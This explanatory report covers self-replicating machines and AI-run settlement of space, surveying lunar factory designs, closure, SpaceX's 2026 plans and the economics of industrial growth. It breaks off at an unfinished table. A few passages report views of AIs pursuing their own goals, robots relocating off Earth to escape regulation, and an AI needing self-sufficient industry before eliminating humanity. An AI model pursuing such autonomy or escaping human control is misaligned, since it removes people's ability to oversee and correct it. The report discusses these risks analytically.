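# Self-replicating machines and the settlement of space by artificial agents: what they would mean for humanity's resources and survival

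## The argument in brief and the terms it uses

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that can build a working copy of itself from raw materials. Mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the 1940s. Much of their interest has been in space, where sunlight and minerals are plentiful and human workers are very expensive to keep alive. No one has yet built one that starts from rock and sunlight. The idea has gained new attention since 2025 because AI might soon be able to run mines, factories and repairs with no people on site, an ability that earlier designs lacked.

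Some writers conclude from this that AI-run machines that copied themselves could settle the Moon, the rest of the Solar System and eventually other stars, sooner and more cheaply than people could. Humanity, or whoever controlled the machines, would then have access to vastly more energy and material than Earth provides. A disaster confined to Earth might matter less, while a war over the new resources, or machines that nobody controls, might matter more. The conclusion rests on claims from engineering, physics, economics and politics, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

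### Terms

A "replicator" is a self-replicating machine, and a whole factory can count as one. If a mine, a smelter, a machine shop and some assembly robots can together produce a second set of the same equipment, the group is a replicator, even though no single member could copy itself alone. Many proposals fall slightly short of this because the factory would still import some parts from Earth, usually computer chips. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, allowed for this in a 1979 speech, in which his proposal depended on "a replicating or nearly self-replicating machine" (reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

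The seed is the first set of machines delivered to a site, from which the factory grows. Frosch imagined a 100-ton seed on the Moon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the same word for missions to other stars. According to the paper, the first successful missions could travel without living humans, carrying only the information and "growth machinery" from which a new civilisation would develop.

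Physical replication differs from software copying itself between computers. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs on their processors. Such a program spreads across hardware that people have already built and plugged in, whereas a physical replicator has to make its hardware, starting from ore. Replicating machines would also copy software, because loading a trained control program onto each newly built robot takes almost no resources and avoids having to train each one.

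In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. OpenAI defines it differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Cotra, 2026). An AI could meet OpenAI's definition inside a data centre and still depend on people to dig the ore and repair the power lines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, considers the debate over whether AGI has already arrived unproductive. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a more concrete milestone: a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. This milestone includes the mines, the chip plants and the robots that operate them. It amounts to a self-sufficient machine economy, meaning an industry run by AI that can maintain and expand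 itself without human labour.

A replicator does not strictly need AGI. NASA's planners in 1980 expected people on Earth to operate the first self-copying factory by remote control, with full autonomy coming later. AGI matters to the argument mainly because it would remove the need for those operators and could speed up the design work.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The loss of potential matters as much as extinction when machines settle space. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes small, fast probes that copy themselves and perhaps settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, under values and rules chosen on Earth before launch. Those values might then persist for an extraordinarily long time. Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or rulers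 controls the future and nobody can displace it. If the values were bad, humanity could survive for billions of years and still lose most of its potential.

### The six premises

Writers who argue for settlement by machines usually rely on some of the following premises and leave the others unstated. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Machines can copy themselves from local materials, such as lunar soil, using local energy.
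2. Their number then grows exponentially, because each copy builds further copies.
3. Machines need less than people do in places such as the Moon.
4. People face voyages of generations to reach other stars.
5. Machines would therefore command most of the resources beyond Earth.
6. This changes humanity's chances of survival.

Suppose a lunar factory builds a copy of itself in one year, and every factory then builds one copy a year. The number of factories grows exponentially, from one to two after a year, four after two years, 1,024 after ten and 1,048,576 after twenty. If only the first factory could build others, still at one a year, there would be 21 after twenty years. The doubling time, which is the time the industry takes to double its productive capacity, is one year in this example. Half of the final million factories appear in the twentieth year, so an observer who counted 32 after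 five years might think the growth unimportant.

The same example shows why complete copying matters. Suppose each new factory needs a set of chips from Earth, and Earth can send 100 sets a year. The doubling stops in the eighth year, when 128 factories would need 128 sets to double again. The industry then gains 100 factories a year and has 1,428 after twenty years. Growth therefore stays exponential only while the supply of every imported part can grow at the same pace.

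The claim that machines need less than people does not depend on self-replication. Gerut (2026), in *'Pure insanity'*, interviewed several people in the space industry who take it for granted. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, said that nobody planning industry on the Moon imagines a human workforce there, because it would be "prohibitively expensive and dangerous". Jim Cantrell, who runs Phantom Space, said a robot needs only electricity and a little lubrication in its joints. Both men have commercial reasons for optimism, but both also described conditions that are hard on machines: abrasive, electrically charged dust, extreme temperature swings, and 14-day nights that would require nuclear power.

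The difficulty of long voyages for people matters only for reaching other stars. The case for using machines on the Moon and the asteroids would stand even if people could cross interstellar space easily. The premise that people are harder to transport than machines also depends on what counts as a person. Living humans might need a generation ship, on which the first crew's descendants would complete the voyage. But 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that probes could store human minds digitally, or carry what is needed to recreate them. Someone who regards a digital mind as a person would then say that people can travel as lightly as machines.

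The weakest step in the argument is probably the "therefore" in premise 5. Machines could do all the mining in the Solar System without owning any of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mostly discusses this case. If one country or company seized resources in space first, it could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting material one and come to dominate the others without fighting them. Machines that "command" resources could therefore be working on them for an owner on Earth, or deciding how to use them. Premises 1 to 4 give good grounds for expecting machines to do the work, but they don't establish who would decide how the resources are used.

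The premise is only that humanity's chances of survival would change, because writers disagree about whether they would rise or fall. 80,000 Hours expects a spacefaring humanity to be more resilient to disasters local to one planet. The political scientist Daniel Deudney would prohibit the colonisation of space and the exploitation of its resources, according to a summary of his case on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. Cotra raises a different concern in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would apparently first need an industry that could run without people, or it would be destroying its own support. A complete replicator would provide such an industry.

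### Going first, going instead of people, and going for their own ends

Discussions of this subject often treat three claims as one: that machines would settle space before people, that they would do so instead of people, and that they would do so for their own ends. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

The least controversial claim is that machines would go first, since they already do. Centauri Dreams (2025) points out that spacecraft can reach the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, while human crews cannot and will not for some time. The same essay says people need not choose between robots and crews. Highly autonomous machines might go ahead, and their discoveries might make human missions possible, perhaps even to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Some engineering plans follow a similar order.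 In the staged programme for robotic industry in Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017), robots grow steadily more autonomous and factories make more and more of their own parts. The last stage is a Solar System full of robots "enabling human presence".

Campa, Szocik and Braddock (2019), in *Why space colonization will be fully automated*, defend the stronger claim that machines would go instead of people. They expect machines, or avatars combining human and machine, to "inhabit" other worlds, with crewed missions in a supporting role. They give three reasons: mining in space is very profitable, humans cannot survive for long periods in outer space, and automation is already the leading trend on Earth. Profit and automation are reasons to give the work to machines, but people could still follow later for other motives, such as curiosity or safety. Only the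 limits of the human body could prevent that, and those limits might matter less if machines could build large, well-shielded habitats first. The forecast also covers only the short term, so it is compatible with people arriving eventually.

The claim that machines would go into space for their own ends is about motives. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In a talk published as organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that AIs which set their own goals will move to where most of the matter and energy is, and will build more AIs and self-replicating robot factories there. TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, a report on another of his speeches, quotes his observation that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects this AI civilisation to expand in a way that humans cannot follow. Abundant resources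 give such an AI a reason to leave, but they do not show that anyone will build an AI with goals of its own. Schmidhuber argues that AIs without the freedom to choose their goals will never become as smart as those that have it. That claim about how intelligence develops is disputable, and evidence about resources on the Moon or the asteroids could not settle it.

Elon University quotes a writer, Platt, who imagined an intermediate case in which robots are programmed to serve people with maximum efficiency. These robots would move some of their operations off Earth to find the cheapest energy and raw materials and the least regulation. Nobody would have told them to go, but they would have no goals of their own in Schmidhuber's sense. Machines obeying a badly chosen instruction could therefore migrate in much the same way as independent ones, which makes it harder to infer machines' goals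 from where they go.

### From von Neumann to the plans of 2026

The theory began in the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann explained in lectures how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. NASA took up the practical side thirty years later. Freitas and Merkle recount that one group at a June 1979 workshop considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. The group estimated that the job would take a factory 6,000 years if it could not copy itself and less than 20 if it could. These were planning estimates, since nobody had a design for a self-copying factory. Frosch nevertheless told an audience that September that engineers could do the necessary development "in a decade or so". The leaders of a 1980 NASA summer study preferred to avoid such a controversial subject, but he pressed them to address it. Four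 participants then formed their own team and proposed a self-copying lunar factory, which NASA's next leadership did not fund. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Will Pave the Way to Mars* looks back on such hopes and notes that none of them has been realized and that everything used in space except solar power still comes from Earth.

Recent interest comes from forecasts about AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argued in March 2025 that AI and dexterous robots could together replace almost all skilled human labour, which would leave an industrial base that could double its own size many times. Forecasters disagree sharply about how soon this might happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that self-sufficient AI will exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% even within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. His main reason is that physical machines have repeatedly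 taken longer than people expected to become reliable and cheap to repair, and Frosch's decade is one example.

Companies have also started to make plans. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX had turned its attention to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, according to Entrepreneur's *SpaceX Wants to Build a City on the Moon in 10 Years* (2026). In August he told investors that robots would help run lunar factories making satellites for AI computing, mostly from local materials but with chips shipped from Earth. Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, cites a professor of construction science who does not find the idea ludicrous, and also cautions that Musk's timelines do not always hold. In a filing described in Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), SpaceX warned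 investors that the plans rely on unproven technologies. The factories that Gerut and Kovac describe would make satellites, and neither reports a plan for them to make more factories.

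## What a machine needs to copy itself, and the designs for a lunar factory

To copy itself, a factory that makes satellites must also be able to make its own equipment, the machines that produced that equipment, and every motor, wire and control box on the site. John von Neumann showed that this is logically possible. It is still unknown whether engineers can do it with lunar soil, and most of the difficulty is in making parts that account for a small fraction of the factory's mass.

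### Von Neumann's scheme

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, answers several old objections to the idea that machines could reproduce. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that self-copying leads to an infinite regress. A machine that copies itself apparently needs a full description of itself, and since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

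Von Neumann avoided the regress by dividing the machine into four parts:

- The constructor (A) reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier (B) duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller (C) starts A and B in the right order.
- The description (D) lists how to build A, B and C. It does not describe itself.

He pictured the machine in a "sea" of loose spare parts, with D stored on a tape. Copying then takes three steps.

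1. The controller runs the constructor on D. The constructor picks up a part, checks whether D calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until a second A, B and C are complete. The new machine has a blank tape, so it cannot do anything yet.
2. The controller runs the copier on D, which writes the same symbols onto the blank tape.
3. The controller switches the new machine on.

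The process starts with one each of A, B, C and D and ends with two of each. It uses D twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a string of symbols to copy. Because the copier does not need to interpret the symbols, D never has to contain a description of itself, which avoids the regress. Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells, which read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for the next cell. The objection about assembly lines also fails if the constructor can build any machine made of the available kinds of parts and is itself made of those parts, because it can then build another constructor.

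This version was informal, and von Neumann wanted a proof. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stan Ulam, he replaced the sea of parts with an infinite grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A square's next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a machine on this grid with a computer, a memory and an arm that reaches into blank squares and sets them to any pattern stored in the memory. He showed that the machine could build a duplicate of itself, fill the duplicate's memory and activate it. In 1968 Codd got the same result with only eight states per square.

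The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but not that anyone can build such a machine. The chessboard has no ore, friction or dust, and blank squares are freely available. In the version with spare parts, somebody has already made the parts. Von Neumann knew how much depended on the choice of starting parts. Freitas and Gilbreath illustrate this with a robot that lacks only a fuse. A similar robot could "reproduce" by pushing the fuse in. A report that a machine has copied itself therefore means little unless we know what the machine started from. A lunar factory would start from soil.

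### Closure

A factory's closure is the share of the things it needs to copy itself that it can supply on site. Freitas and Gilbreath consider several kinds separately. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material it contains, and parts closure if it can make every one of its component parts. Energy closure requires enough power in a usable form. Information closure requires that the factory can direct all this work without outside control. A lunar factory that people ran by radio from Earth might make all its own parts and still lack information closure.

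A factory that can make a part must also make it in sufficient numbers, and fast enough to finish the copy in the time allowed. A single percentage does not show these distinctions. The percentage also depends on what is measured, since a factory could make 95% of its own mass and still import half of the different kinds of parts in it.

Gaps in closure are hard to fill because each new machine brings new parts with it. If a factory cannot make its own bearings, the designers add a bearing grinder, and then something has to make the grinder's spindle and abrasive wheel. Suppose the original design has N kinds of parts, and that making each kind requires on average m further kinds that were not on the list. Those additions need further additions in turn, so the full list is

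N + mN + m²N + … = N / (1 − m), if m is less than 1.

With m at 0.5 the list doubles, and with m at 0.9 it grows tenfold. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends and full closure is impossible. Freitas and Gilbreath state that m must be below 1, and they think real machines meet this condition because they share so many shafts, motors and wires that a limited set of tools can make them all. Industry on Earth supports their view, since people and machines together make all existing machines, but that industry covers a planet and employs billions of people. Freitas and Gilbreath admit that nobody knew the smallest size at which a machine economy could sustain itself, so every design for a small seed is partly a guess about that size.

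Studies before 1980 estimated closure of 90 to 96% for factories in space. The rest would be imported parts that weigh little and are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers nicknamed these parts "vitamins". The factories would have made other products rather than copies of themselves, so the estimates are weak evidence about replicators.

### From soil to finished machine

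The soil of the Moon's dark plains is a good source of structural material but is short of other elements. It averages 41% oxygen, 20% silicon and 13% iron by mass, according to Freitas and Gilbreath, and calcium, aluminium, magnesium and titanium bring the total to about 98%. Carbon makes up only 104 parts per million, nitrogen 95, hydrogen 55, chlorine 26 and copper 14.

The 1980 team measured the effect of scarcity with an extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil that a factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of product:

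R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the refinery recovers, which the team assumed to be 93%. If half of the factory's mass were iron, R for iron would be about 4. If only 1% were carbon, R for carbon would be about 103, and for 1% copper it would be about 750. If a refinery extracts the elements one after another from the same soil, the element with the highest R determines how much soil it has to process.

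The results strongly favour simple machines. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry used would need 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of product, while the team's own 18-element design needed 45 kg. Either factory could reach 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kg. Going from 90% to full closure multiplies the digging by ten to a thousand, and designers can avoid this only by importing some materials or doing without the rare ones. The calculation probably underestimates the soil needed for rare elements, because it assumes that a refinery could recover 93% of an element present at a few parts per million.

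Digging is the easiest stage. In the 1980 design, robots resembling front loaders dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory, carry it to hoppers and later fill the inner edge of the pit with the waste. The first serious problem is supplying the reagents for refining. The team planned to separate the minerals with an electric field and then dissolve them in hydrofluoric acid. The acid contains fluorine, another scarce element, so the refining plant would have to recover nearly all of it. The smallest practical plant weighs about a tonne, and the design has two of 1,250 kg each.

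Carbon and chlorine cause a similar difficulty in plastics. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, a 2016 paper by Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, restricts plastic to uses such as flexible wire insulation and the thin layers inside motor cores. He chooses silicones, whose backbone is silicon and oxygen, to save carbon. To make them, a plant would turn methane and steam into methanol, combine that with hydrogen chloride, pass the product over hot silicon with a copper catalyst, and add water. The last step recovers the hydrogen chloride, but each new factory needs an initial stock, so Ellery would import salt from Earth. He counts this as an advantage because people could stop the replication by withholding the salt.

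Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), a group of NASA scientists and engineers, are much less worried about carbon. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, they point to ice near the lunar poles that contains carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and nitrogen compounds. The scarcity of carbon therefore depends a good deal on where the factory is. A polar site also gets more sunlight. They estimate that, with panels that follow the Sun, a factory on a high polar ridge could run for 70% of each lunar month, compared with 40% nearer the equator.

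Foundries can cast rough parts from basalt, iron or aluminium, but some parts must be more precise. The 1980 team would have finished those with lasers, which are precision instruments that the factory would also have to copy. Ellery prefers to melt metal with electron beams, because an electron gun is a kind of vacuum tube and his factory would make vacuum tubes anyway. He chooses many of his machines this way, accepting worse performance if one production line can serve several purposes.

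Computer chips are the largest gap in what a lunar factory could make for itself. A modern chip plant costs around $10 billion, according to Ellery, and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes and large stocks of reagents. He considers such a plant "totally infeasible as part of a self-replicating system". The designs for a lunar factory differ mainly in whether chips are sent from Earth, made on the Moon only once the industry there is large, or not used at all.

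Energy involves the same choice between performance and simplicity. Efficient solar cells need silicon prepared almost as carefully as the silicon in chips, and Ellery expects cells that a lunar factory could easily make to be only 1 to 5% efficient. He would instead concentrate sunlight with mirrors or lenses and convert the heat to electricity with thermionic devices, in which a hot surface gives off electrons. These devices are also related to the vacuum tube, and he thinks even a primitive one could reach about 10% efficiency. Flywheels would store energy for the two-week lunar night.

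### NASA's factory of 1980

The best-known design is a disc 120 metres across, with a computer at the centre and separate sectors for chemistry, part-making and assembly. A roof of solar cells covers it, three or four metres above the ground. The seed lands in one piece on a site that orbiting cameras have mapped. Robots put up a small temporary solar array and radio beacons for navigation, level the ground and begin to pave it. They then move the computer to the centre and build outwards. Unpacking takes a year, after which the factory can make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

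The figures of 100 tonnes and one year were starting assumptions, not results. The team chose 100 tonnes because it was roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, it lay between earlier estimates for other kinds of factory, and Frosch had already used it in his 1979 speech. One year seemed a reasonable trial value for the copying time. The team then estimated that equipment able to produce 100 tonnes in a year would have a mass of 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. The wide range in mass comes mostly from the chemical plant, which was estimated at 15 to 76 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath call their numbers "only crude estimates" and present the design as a proof of principle. It shows that 100 tonnes is not an absurd figure, but it does not show that 100 tonnes would be enough.

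The team estimated that the computers would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Storing the instructions is no longer an obstacle, although someone still has to write them. The team considered both remote control from Earth and a crew that would live in the factory and help it reproduce.

Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that a lunar factory could in principle make everything it needs to copy itself, but that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% on site and import the rest.

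### Starting with cruder machines

Metzger and colleagues accept that a complete seed would be too heavy to launch, so they propose sending equipment that cannot copy itself. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. The excavators weigh 0.35 tonnes in total, compared with 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots in the 1980 design. The lower figure is based on excavators that engineers had since built and tested.

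This first set of machines makes a second set that is worse. The refinery can produce only poor alloys, so the new machines need thicker parts and weigh two and a half times as much. Each generation after that is better than the last, through the sixth. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting the Moon with the machines of the 1700s and advancing to present-day technology within a few decades. This could happen faster than the original Industrial Revolution because nobody would have to invent the technology again.

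Imports from Earth fall as the local industry improves. At first Earth sends complete electronics boxes, and later only chips. The aim is for the third generation of industry to make 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. The fourth generation builds the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. These machines need dust-free laboratories, so the third generation must first make 80 tonnes of construction equipment. Electronics, which are hard to make, account for roughly 390 kg of the first 7.7 tonnes of equipment, or about 5%, which is close to the old estimates for imported parts.

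Landing as little as 12 tonnes from Earth over about twenty years would give the Moon 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. If the factories worked as fast as they could, they would need 41 tonnes from Earth and could bring the totals to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

These numbers come from a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time. Metzger and colleagues varied the inputs widely and found that the plan still worked under most changes, but that it was sensitive to the speed of the printers. The main case assumes 0.5 kilograms an hour. Commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15, and at that rate one generation might need ten years to make the next instead of two. They propose printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which seems sensible, since foundries are faster than printers at making many identical objects. The estimate also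 leaves out the cost of developing the machines and of paying people to operate them from Earth.

### Doing without chips

Ellery tries to reach closure from the start by shortening the list of materials, parts and processes until one small factory can handle everything on it. The main material is iron. Hydrogen at 900°C removes oxygen from ilmenite, a common lunar mineral, and leaves iron and titanium dioxide. Adding up to 3% silicon to the iron makes steel for motor cores, and adding 9 to 18% tungsten makes tool steel. For electrical wire, he chooses an alloy that is about half iron, with nearly all the rest nickel and cobalt. Nickel and cobalt are rare in lunar soil, so he would look for them among the remains of iron asteroids that struck the Moon.

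He argues that a printer that could make a complete electric motor, with its sensors and controls, could make almost any machine, because lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and the printers themselves are largely arrangements of motors. For the controls, he replaces chips with vacuum tubes, which were used in the first programmable electronic computers. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War, had 2,400 of them. Tubes resist radiation well and can be very durable. One in a BBC transmitter worked for 232,592 hours. He would wire the tubes into small networks of artificial neurons, each built for a particular task, and have a printer make a new circuit whenever the factory needed one.

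This is the most complete answer to the chip problem, but it does not fit well with the reason for the recent interest in replicators, which is that forecasters now expect AI to do the work of the absent engineers. Today's AI runs on chips with billions of transistors and could not plausibly run on a few thousand vacuum tubes. Ellery later writes in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that a self-replicating probe could not work without sufficiently capable AI. A factory that gave up chips to achieve matter closure would therefore need much simpler control methods than today's AI, or would have to take its orders from computers on Earth and so lose information closure.

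The first lunar chips in Metzger and colleagues' plan would be much coarser than those from Earth, so they might not need a modern plant like the one Ellery prices at $10 billion. But even older types of chip need very pure silicon and a supply of reagents, and coarse chips would still be poor hardware for modern AI.

The 2025 paper is mainly about what traces alien probes might have left in the Solar System, and it calls self-replication "a near-term capability for humanity". It also says that lunar materials would be enough to build a nuclear reactor similar to Magnox, an early British type. The reactor would provide power through the two-week lunar night, but it would require more kinds of parts.

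### Factories that people guide

Other designs give up full closure and keep people in charge. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes a factory that makes simple machines and parts from local material and gets its most complicated machinery from Earth. Operators on Earth would probably run a lunar factory by remote control. On Mars, Mercury or the asteroids, the signal delay is too long for that, so astronauts would have to live beside the factory, and their number would grow with it. Shubov counts the factory as having doubled when its mass, power and output of machines have doubled, even though it would not make an exact copy of itself.

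Nobody had built a fully self-replicating factory when he wrote, and he thinks nobody may do so until after people have colonised the Solar System, perhaps with the work of trillions of experts. Even for the guided version, he suggests that designing the system that shapes and assembles parts may take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

Remote operation is practical on the Moon because a signal takes only about two and a half seconds to make the round trip. For delicate work such as screwing parts together, Metzger and colleagues would have the operator control a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, while the real robot copies the movements a moment later. They consider this temporary, because the number of operators has to rise with the number of robots and the method fails beyond the Moon. Ellery also allows for supervision from Earth, but says it must be minimal for the same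 reason.

| Design | Mass sent from Earth | Electronics | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1980 study (Freitas and Gilbreath) | 100-tonne seed | Made on site, or partly imported | People on Earth at first, later autonomous |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes over about 20 years | Imported at first, all local by the sixth generation | People on Earth at first, nearly autonomous by the end |
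| Ellery | 1 tonne, assumed in a cost example | Vacuum tubes made on site | Mostly autonomous |
| Shubov | Minimum seed still to be designed | Complex equipment imported | People on Earth, or astronauts beyond the Moon |

The masses in the table describe different things, so the fall from 100 tonnes to 1 does not show progress towards a lighter replicator. The 100 tonnes is for a factory that can copy itself from the start, while the 12 tonnes is for initial equipment that cannot. Ellery's 1 tonne is a round number, not derived from a list of parts, that he uses to show how launch costs fall when a seed multiplies. Of the four proposals, the guided factory depends least on technology that does not exist, and its machines also replace people least.

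### What engineers have built

Freitas and Merkle describe the 1980 team's proposal for testing the idea on Earth. First, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from large ready-made pieces, such as circuit cards and sections of limb. Engineers would then give it smaller and smaller pieces, down to single chips, motors, bearings and gears. Finally, the arms would build the machines that make those pieces. The unfunded plan is attractive because each step has a clear test and the starting material gets steadily closer to raw metal.

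The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print its own plastic parts but not the metal rods that stiffen it or its motors, electronics and sensors. A person has to assemble the new printer and supply the plastic and electricity. Ellery nevertheless treats the RepRap as a first step, and his laboratory set out to print a motor.

Ellery's attempts to print a motor show how hard one ordinary part can be to make. The first motor used wires of a metal that contracts when heated, in a printed plastic body. The printed layers were so coarse that the moving parts rubbed. His team rebuilt it in aluminium and steel, and it turned, but the wires had to cool between pulls and it made only about one revolution a second. Ellery rejected a design with quartz "fingers" because quartz is too brittle. He then tried a conventional motor with a core of thin steel layers separated by plastic. A laser printer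 made the steel layers, but it joined them with small struts that would let stray currents flow through the core and waste energy. The wire coils still had to be wound and assembled separately. His team also built a two-neuron circuit that steered a small robot around obstacles, though he had yet to show that a printer could make such circuits.

Other teams have tested parts of the mining and refining. Metzger and colleagues mention field trials of excavators, and tests on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010 of equipment that extracted oxygen from soil. They note that these were only basic oxygen systems, and that more complex chemistry would have to be adapted from industry on Earth.

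These results cover digging, some of the chemistry and the printing of simple parts. None shows a machine copying itself unaided, because in each case people supplied the materials and the difficult components, and put the pieces together. Ellery sees "no fundamental hindrances" to printing a motor and concludes that self-replicating machines are within reach. His experiments support the claim that no physical law prevents them. They provide much less evidence about how long the work would take, since a factory has thousands of parts and his team needed several designs to get most of the way to making one.

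### SpaceX's announcements of 2026

The "self-growing city" Musk announced in February 2026 sounds like a replicator. The satellite factories he described in August are more modest and would make components for Starmind, a planned constellation of up to a million AI satellites, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*. The solar panels and radiators would be made from lunar material, and an electromagnetic launcher on the surface would throw the satellites into space. SpaceX gave no detailed plan for the robots that would run the factories.

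This choice of products makes sense because panels and radiators are heavy, repetitive and fairly simple, while the chips, which are light and difficult to make, would come from Earth. Engineers proposed the same division of labour around 1980. But it gives closure only for the satellite. A plant might make 95% of a satellite's mass on the Moon and still be unable to make any of its own furnaces, presses or robots. To grow without ever larger deliveries from Earth, it would need to make those as well, and the August statements include no explanation of how it would.

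According to Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026), Musk has also suggested that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, could become the first von Neumann machine. The article is about a video of Optimus robots building a lunar base. A seller of Tesla accessories made the video, and it shows no real mission, though it can easily be mistaken for a company plan.

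A humanoid robot alone could not be the kind of von Neumann machine needed on the Moon. Its hands might do the constructor's assembly work, but it has no mine, refinery, foundry or chip plant. In the lunar design by Metzger and colleagues, three humanoid assemblers make up about 450 kg, or 6%, of the first 7.7 tonnes of equipment. In the 1980 factory, the robots for assembly and repair account for roughly 4 to 5 tonnes of about 100. Optimus could supply that share, which would be valuable because assembly is the task for which earlier designers relied most on robots that did not yet exist.

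Tesla could test a weaker claim on Earth. If one Optimus assembled another from finished motors, batteries and circuit boards, it would pass the first step of the 1980 test plan. That would be a notable achievement in robotics, although people and ordinary factories would still have made nearly everything inside the new robot.

Freitas and Merkle cite a 1994 report that Japan was considering a lunar station "built entirely by robots", to be completed by 2024. No such station exists. SpaceX is better placed in one respect, because it is developing Starship, the rocket that would have to carry the equipment to the Moon. In August, Starship was preparing for its 14th test flight.

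## How fast a self-replicating industry could grow

No one has built a lunar factory, so its doubling time has never been measured, and the one-year doubling time in NASA's 1980 design was only a trial value. The most detailed recent estimates start from industry on Earth, because governments record what each industry buys and how much equipment it owns. Researchers can use those records to estimate how fast industry could grow if it no longer needed workers.

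### The Von Neumann growth rate

An industry that grows at a constant rate g multiplies its capacity by e^(gt) in t years. Its doubling time is therefore

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

An economy growing at a rate of 0.03 a year doubles in 23 years. At a rate of 0.7, it doubles in about one year instead of growing by 70%, because the growth compounds continuously.

Von Neumann, who also studied self-copying machines, worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything beyond its running costs. Suppose an economy makes only one product, a general-purpose machine. Each machine produces 0.5 new machines a year, after covering the materials and energy it uses, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The Von Neumann growth rate is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.4, or about 1.7 years. If the owners consumed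 half the surplus, the rate would fall to 0.2 and the doubling time would rise to about 3.5 years.

When an economy has more than one industry, its growth also depends on how machines are divided between them. Suppose a machine in a workshop can make one new machine a year from a tonne of steel, and a machine in a steelworks can make a tonne of steel a year. An economy with 100 machines grows fastest with 50 in each. It then makes 50 machines a year, loses 10 to wear and grows by 40, the same rate as before. If 80 of the machines were in steelworks, the workshops could make only 20 new ones a year, and the economy would at first grow by only 10 machines a year despite the surplus steel.

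For hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's annual output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is new equipment. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which output equals the sum of these three uses and every industry grows at the same rate.

The figures for A come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The figures for B and D come from companion tables, which list the machines and buildings each industry owns. The latest detailed American set covers about 400 industries in 2017.

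### Binder's estimates

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applies these tables to a fully automated economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that AGI exists and can control robots, and that no other technology improves. Labour then becomes one more product that industry can make. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would cover its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. He finds that such an economy, using American production methods of 2017, could double its physical output about once a year.

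Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends much of the rest replacing old equipment. Extra factories would do little good without people to staff them. Once industry can make its own workers, it can reinvest much more.

The headline of one year covers a range of cases. In the table, each row adds an assumption to the row before.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
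|---|---|---|
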